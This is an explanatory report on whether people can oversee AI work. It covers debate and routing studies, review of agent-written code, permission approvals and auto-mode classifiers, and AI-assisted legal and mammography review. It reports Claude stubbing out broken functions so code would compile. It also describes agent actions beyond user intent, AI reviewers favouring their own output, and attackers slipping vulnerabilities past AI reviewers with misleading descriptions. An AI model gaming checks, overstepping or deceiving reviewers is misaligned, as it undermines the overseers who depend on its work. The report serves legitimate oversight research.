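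The two studies differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference explains their different results. It would be useful to give Recchia and colleagues' questions to people who see quotes but no answer. Both studies found that people have trouble rejecting an AI's wrong conclusion when they see it along with reasons to believe it.

In both studies, the researchers could mark the results only because experts knew the correct answers, so neither study shows that people can supervise an AI on questions that no person can answer. Jain and colleagues expect correct answers to become harder to obtain as models improve, which would make it harder to tell whether any form of help works.

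### Does routing work on other tasks?

Routing works only if people and AI make different mistakes and a signal shows which of them to trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those conditions hold more widely. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception.

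The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of people were right on 49.9%. Routing questions between them by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added 8.9 points. The system missed most of that gain because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people often adopted its answer. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

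The other method broke each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer the parts on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-checking, but made no difference on the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions concerned what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was being deceptive. This gap is worrying because detecting deception is one of the main reasons to have people oversee advanced AI.

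### Debates and the missing comparison

Debate has produced better results with human judges, though the size of the benefit depends on what researchers compare it with. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, one copy argued for one answer.

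People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after they heard a single adviser. But the researchers had told the adviser which side to argue, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Always trusting it would have given roughly 50% accuracy, while trusting an ordinary model's own answers might have given much higher accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the adviser's reliability matters. People chose the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it, and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would match the debate group's. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, it would be 79%. People might well trust a more reliable adviser more, which would make them more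 accurate overall but worse at catching its errors.

Assigning the adviser a side makes sense because oversight has to work even if a model is trying to mislead people, and an adviser that is nearly always right gives researchers few chances to see how people handle a persuasive falsehood. The experiment therefore supports debate as a protection against misleading advice, but it doesn't show that debate works better than trusting a model that is usually right.

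The same applies to a newer and larger project, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued the assigned sides. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

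Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to five commercial models chosen to be less capable than the debater. With no debate and no instructions about what to believe, these models answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. Each was at least 27 percentage points more accurate than the people who had read a debate. The answers were probably in the models' training data, so this advantage may not extend to questions that are new to everyone.

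Combining several people's judgements helped more than having them talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues counted votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident voters, groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Judgements in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were rated that high. A routing system could therefore use people's confidence as well as the AI's.

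A fairer test would compare debate with an adviser that argues for the answer it favours. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force the adviser to defend false answers, but its judges are AI models. When Recchia and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no oversight method that had passed this test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Rahman, Carro and their colleagues did not attempt the test in their debate experiments with people.

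## Can people still review work that AI agents produce?

AI agents can now write code much faster than people can read it. Engineers therefore rely more on tests, review by other AI models, and limits on what an agent may do without permission. All three catch errors, but people approve most permission requests from coding agents without much scrutiny, and AI reviewers miss some kinds of errors.

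### How much time is left for each line?

*The Final Bottleneck* points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so engineers could check each other's work and still have time to write their own. That is no longer true at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Citing the company's filing to go public, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

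The time available to review each line depends on how long engineers spend reviewing, which the company has not published. Suppose an engineer in 2024 added 100 lines a day and someone spent an hour reviewing them. Suppose also that people still review every line and that a line is no easier to review than before.

| Code per engineer | Lines per day | Time per line with one hour of review | Time per line with eight hours of review |
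|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 100 | 36 seconds | Not needed |
| 8 times as much | 800 | 4.5 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 45 times as much | 4,500 | 0.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The middle row uses the figure for the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At that level, engineers who did nothing but review could just have reviewed all the code at the 2024 pace. With 45 times as much code, they could review only about 18% of it that carefully. This percentage assumes that review used to take an eighth of the working day, but it does not depend on the 100-line figure.

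Code per engineer may not have grown more than fivefold between the two quarters, because the earlier figure describes the typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running huge automated projects could pull up. The filing also doesn't define "contribution." Anthropic itself warned in June that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But someone still has to check code that adds little value. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitClear data in which roughly four times as much code came with only about a tenth more value delivered.

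Other companies face a milder version of the problem. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites Faros AI data showing that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), while review time per request rose by 91%. Much of that time is probably waiting, but if it were all reading, these teams would be spending almost four times as long on review as before. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, according to customers, many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely.

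### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust.

The translation covered the original's 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. The new code was longer, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 a day. To keep up, Sumner would have had to read more than three lines a second for eight hours every day. At ten seconds a line, reading them all would have taken about 350 working days.

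Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but relied mostly on other checks. The Rust compiler, which rejects code with certain memory errors, at one point listed about 16,000 problems to fix. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, under instructions to assume the change was wrong.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written it in a different language from both the old and new versions, so it could test both in the same way. On one Linux system, it made 1.39 million checks in about 60,000 tests. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, and merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms.

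Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it. For instance, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced some broken functions with empty stand-ins. The code would have compiled, but those functions would not have worked. Sumner gave the AI reviewers a new rule to reject such workarounds, rather than repairing the code himself.

Tests show that a program works correctly in the cases someone thought to test. If 60,000 tests were a random sample of how people use Bun, passing all of them would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one use in 20,000 fails. But developers choose which cases to test, so the remaining failures are likely to be in situations they did not consider.

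The translation introduced 19 known bugs in things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a temporary setting of 64 where the original used 2,048. It cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Another appeared only in the release version, because Rust leaves certain internal checks out of that version, along with any work done inside them.

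Tests can also miss bugs for years. Bun's developers had been running the same test suite on the old version, which still contained 128 bugs that the new release fixes.

A translation is also unusually easy to test, because the old program shows what the new one should do. For a new feature, someone has to decide what counts as correct. If an agent misunderstands the request and writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and every test will pass. A reviewer with little time may therefore learn more from reading the tests than the code.

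### Do an AI's comments help people find serious bugs?

An AI can also read the code first and leave comments for a human reviewer. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024) reports an early controlled experiment in which 29 experts reviewed programs with or without a review that a language model had already written.

The experts considered most of the AI's points valid. With its help, they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews. They also tended to look at the places the AI had marked instead of searching the rest of the code.

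The comments therefore seem to have guided the experts' search more than they added to it. This would explain why the experts found more of the small problems that the AI had pointed out, but no more of the serious ones. A current model would probably point out more of the serious bugs. But its comments could distract reviewers from other code just as much, and reviewers who trust a better model may search that code even less.

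Anthropic's newer figures come from its own engineering work rather than an experiment. After the company began running AI review on nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures don't measure how many of the comments identified bugs.

Anthropic also checked past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is evidence that AI review can add something to human review. However, the estimate is right only if engineers would have acted on each warning, which is less likely if the reviewer also raises many false ones. Anthropic does not report how many false warnings it raises.

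### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

People also supervise coding agents while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic put the share of these requests that users accepted at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival agent Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

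A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, and neither does a high rate of agreement with an AI's labels. If 3% of requests are bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, so a higher approval rate for commands doesn't prove inattention either.

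Experienced users check fewer of an agent's actions in advance but interrupt it more often. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces a study by Anthropic, reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%.

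Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who has switched off approval requests can object only by interrupting. People who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have been different from the start. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped in time.

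To measure that, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. (The change affected only the text on the screen, so approving it did no harm.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI system that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The published figures imply this breakdown:

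| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI stopped 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and the testers stopped 13.6%. Adding the testers' review to the AI's would have stopped only six more, because the testers rejected 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have rejected about 16, so the commands that got past the AI were apparently harder for people as well.

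Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI's rejection rate stayed the same. This fits the research on repeated alerts, although the testers who reached 50 requests may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Even if the true detection rate were three times the measured rate, people would miss most of the dangerous commands.

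Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode allowed 17% of them. Its quick first filter allowed only 6.6%, but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter blocks, which reduces the false alarms to 0.4% but lets more overreaching actions through.

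In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the AI here because they know what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

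### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI reviewers don't get tired and can check everything, which can make up for a fairly low catch rate. Suppose a person has time to review 18% of the code and finds 80% of the bugs in it, while an AI reviews all of the code and finds a third of the bugs. The person catches 14% of all the bugs and the AI catches 33%. Together they catch 43%, provided that the bugs one misses are no harder for the other to find.

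An AI reviewer's performance also depends on the information it gets from other software. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested 11 configurations of language models on 916 pairs of functions, which are small units of a program. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and a version in which programmers had fixed it. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, some wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and some wrongly listed an existing check as missing. The models could detect any of the false notes by reading the code.

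False assurances reduced the share of flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. For DeepSeek-Chat, the share fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes increased it. DeepSeek-Chat judged 79% of the repaired functions correctly after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes, because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it found.

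During a review, the same model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it, but it often did not check during a review. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial had a similar weakness, as did the AI reviewer that Lijo misled about an error rate.

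Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims worked well at first, but the gain on new functions was smaller and not statistically significant. Verifying each claim in a separate step and showing the model the results was more dependable. On 300 new pairs, DeepSeek-Chat found 66% of flaws despite false assurances, up from 54% without this step. A second model improved by six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

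The researchers invented the false notes and showed each function in isolation, so the size of the effect may differ in real projects. The effect also varied between models. One model was hardly affected by the notes, but it called nearly everything vulnerable, so it would be of little use as a reviewer.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the bugs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is

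m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs, they both miss the same 4% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. When ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches no bugs that the first missed.

Different language models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Using another company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than it seems to, and two copies of the same model, like those that reviewed each change to Bun, probably make even more of the same mistakes. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers, as Sumner did, keeps it from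 persuading them but does not give them different abilities.

AI reviewers can also favour AI work. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Such a model might choose an agent's faulty draft over an engineer's correction. The risk is smaller when the AI has to point to a specific bug, because someone can run the code and see whether the bug is real.

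AI reviewers don't get tired, but a model with a blind spot may miss the same kind of bug in every change it reviews. A person who misses a bug late in the afternoon may notice the next one like it in the morning. Attackers can also keep trying until they find wording that works. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions of code changes, refined them over repeated attempts, and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI reviewers.

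## When does AI assistance make reviewers both faster and more accurate?

In two randomised studies, people who worked with AI finished cases faster and made fewer mistakes. One gave law students an assistant for checking debt cases, and the other used AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. These studies are the best evidence that speed and review capacity can rise together, although most experiments on people working with AI have had worse results.

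### Debt cases in Los Angeles

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company without hearing the other side. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so court staff may be the only people who check the company's papers. They spend about four minutes on each case, although the files average 55 pages and they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

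*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that the company had won in this way. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, another type of error should have reduced the award, and in 32%, the company should have had to correct mistakes before getting a judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, copies out passages and discards any it cannot locate in the original file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives its reasons. The reviewer sees the passages and can open the pages they came from.

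To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Reduction in mistakes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
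| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60%* | 7%* |
| Sworn statement | 97% | 99% | 57%* | 30% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

(* Not statistically significant.)

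On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about 13 seconds (26%) less on each requirement.

Most of the improvement was in false alarms. Each group made 1,428 decisions, and the published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | 145 | 77 |
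| All mistakes | 167 | 91 |

Students caught 84% of defects with the assistant and 75% without it. That is a real gain in review capacity if it holds up, but the difference is eight defects, and six of those came from one requirement, that the sum requested match the original claim. On the three requirements where mistakes fell significantly, students caught 55 of 65 defects with the assistant and 53 without it.

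The assistant was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements. Students who used it were about 94% accurate, compared with 93% for the assistant alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. However, students also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly, so some over-reliance remained.

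The assistant made roughly 100 mistakes on these cases. If students caught more than half of them, then more than a third of the students' own 91 mistakes must have come from overruling correct advice.

The students were new to the work, but they had more than twice as long per case as court staff and followed an explicit checklist, so those without the assistant were probably more thorough than the court. In a sample of 92 cases requesting a default judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had serious defects. Under the court's time pressure, the assistant might help more, or staff might check its advice less. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself.

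### Which mammogram readings the AI replaced

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

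The AI therefore replaced the second reading of most mammograms, but a person still read every one. Microsoft's phishing agent, by contrast, shortens the queue by closing emails without a person reading them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which include cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. The next table combines the two reports.

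| | Two radiologists, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI.

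The radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. The AI marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk. The radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them.

The results for cancers between screenings are reassuring but less striking. The rate was 12% lower with AI, which could be due to chance, but the trial did establish that it was not substantially higher. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers. However, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and screening with AI did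 not find more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

Other screening programmes have seen similar gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a non-randomised study in which radiologists found 17% more cancers with 34% less reading.

MASAI did not measure how well radiologists caught cancers that the AI had missed, but a much smaller experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion* did. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. But a screening programme can find more cancers overall while its radiologists get worse at catching the ones its AI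 misses.

### Most combinations do worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread of scores within them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

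The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Stronger alone | Combination compared with the stronger one |
|---|---|
| Person | Better (g = 0.46) |
| AI | Worse (g = −0.54) |

In each of two tasks from the same set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

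Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues note that the average loss did not appear among studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The measures also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the AI agents may have extracted some data incorrectly.

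The debt study is a partial exception to this pattern. The AI alone did better than people alone on every requirement, yet people working with it did about as well as the AI alone, or better. MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows an improvement over radiologists working without AI but can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than the AI alone.

### Is it because checking is cheap?

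The debt study may have had good results because students could verify a recommendation by reading a quoted line. The time savings fit this explanation. Students saved the most time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of a payment. They saved less when they knew where to look or had to reason about what they found, as with the chain of companies that had owned a debt.

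The assistant prevented far more false alarms than missed defects, which may be because quotations help students find evidence. Unassisted students who wrongly rejected a requirement had presumably often overlooked evidence in the file that a quotation would have shown them. Quotations are less useful when the evidence is missing, because there is nothing to quote and students have to search the file to be sure.

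Every assisted student saw both recommendations and quotations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Worledge and colleagues cite a study that comes closer, in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from an AI increased over-reliance but highlighting did not. People who saw a wrong suggestion in any form still did worse than those who saw none.

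Radiologists can also check a mark on a mammogram quickly by looking at the marked spot, but verifying an open-ended diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review suggests that physicians gained little because they could not easily tell when the advice was right, though the trial did not test this.

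The explanation that best fits both successes and this failure is that AI assistance helps when reviewers can easily check it. This also fits the Google DeepMind experiment in which quotations without a verdict helped beginners.

### Is it because people concentrate on harder cases?

This explains much of the time saved in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same version of the AI on Norwegian mammograms and found that it gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. Second readings in MASAI therefore probably went mostly to the mammograms where they were likely to matter.

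But reassigning readers does not explain why they found more cancers, because mammograms with the top score had two readers, as they would have had without AI, and most others had one instead of two. Lighter workloads for radiologists in the AI group do not explain it either, because the same 16 people read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

The additional cancers more likely came from what the AI showed the radiologists. They could see the risk score before they read a mammogram and display marks on suspicious areas afterwards. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence them. Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is relatively common in a group of mammograms, and raise fewer false alarms when they know it is rare. The low-prevalence effect would then help the programme, at least when the scores are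 right.

The scores are less helpful for the cancers that are hardest to detect. In the Norwegian data, only 45% of cancers diagnosed between screenings had received the top score. In MASAI, usually only one reader would examine a cancer with a lower score, and that reader would also know that its AI risk score was lower.

Students in both groups of the debt study reviewed every requirement, so a team can gain speed and accuracy without dividing the work differently. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

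Claims about better targeting also depend on what people do with the AI's flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of applications for US food benefits. Choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags for specific errors. The simulation assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking a whole category, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. These assumptions are plausible if flags make checking easier, but no real reviewers took part. In the combined method, the simulated reviewers also never searched a flagged case for errors the AI had not flagged.

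### Does it help to decide before seeing the verdict?

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice cannot explain the debt results, because the students saw the recommendations from the start. Radiologists in MASAI read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, but they already knew the AI's risk score. They formed their own view of where a cancer might be, but their judgment of how likely one was wasn't independent of the AI.

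Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. People either answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

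| | No AI | AI shown immediately with an explanation | AI with one of the three delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delays more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that people with a delay were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its answer immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than a pause.

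People found the systems with delays more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the delays. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 alerts also adds up to more than eight hours of waiting.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations in that experiment. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such designs can make automation bias worse.

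Answering before seeing the AI's answer may protect people's judgement mainly when they are confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, people who had been more confident were less likely to switch, even after the researchers adjusted for who was right. Confidence helps when it is justified, but it can also make people keep a wrong answer. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also answered first, yet they still over-relied on the AI, giving up some right answers for its wrong ones.

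Organisations can also keep the judgements separate without asking anyone to answer twice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than the conventional method, but both radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

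Radiologists may also find fewer cancers when they read independently of the AI. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which adding AI to one radiologist's reading found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists did, far below MASAI's 29%. They suggest that MASAI's increase may have been larger because its radiologists could use the AI's information while reading, although the software also differed.

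### Do people lose the skill they need to check the AI?

A reviewer who works with AI for years may become worse at finding what the AI misses. The evidence so far comes mainly from colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies also done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. They may have come to depend on the AI to mark possible growths. But the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

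*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
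| Up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors. Once the doctors stopped using it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' ages. So the trial found no lasting loss of skill, but also no sign that the AI had taught the less experienced doctors to find more growths on their own.

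The Norwegian result weakens the case for a rapid loss of skill without ruling it out. For the experienced doctors, the data are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Most doctors used the AI for only 100 to 300 colonoscopies, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer after it was removed. Unlike the Norwegian study, the Polish one counted adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be easier to overlook.

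Neither study followed doctors through years of routine use or tested whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes while using it. A doctor could still be able to find growths without the AI but search less carefully when it is on.

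## How can an organisation show that its reviewers are really checking?

To find out whether reviewers would notice a mistake, an organisation needs items whose right answer it knows, because signatures and logs record only that someone approved an item and how long they had it open. It can plant errors in the queue, have someone redo a sample of the finished work, or examine a sample of what the AI cleared. Airports have the longest experience of planting errors.

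### Fake guns in real luggage

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) announced that US baggage scanners would start showing screeners, at random moments, a picture of a gun or another threat that was not in the bag, and recording their responses. Airports in many countries now use this method, called threat image projection. The software typically adds a fake threat to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image, so the test cannot hide a real weapon.

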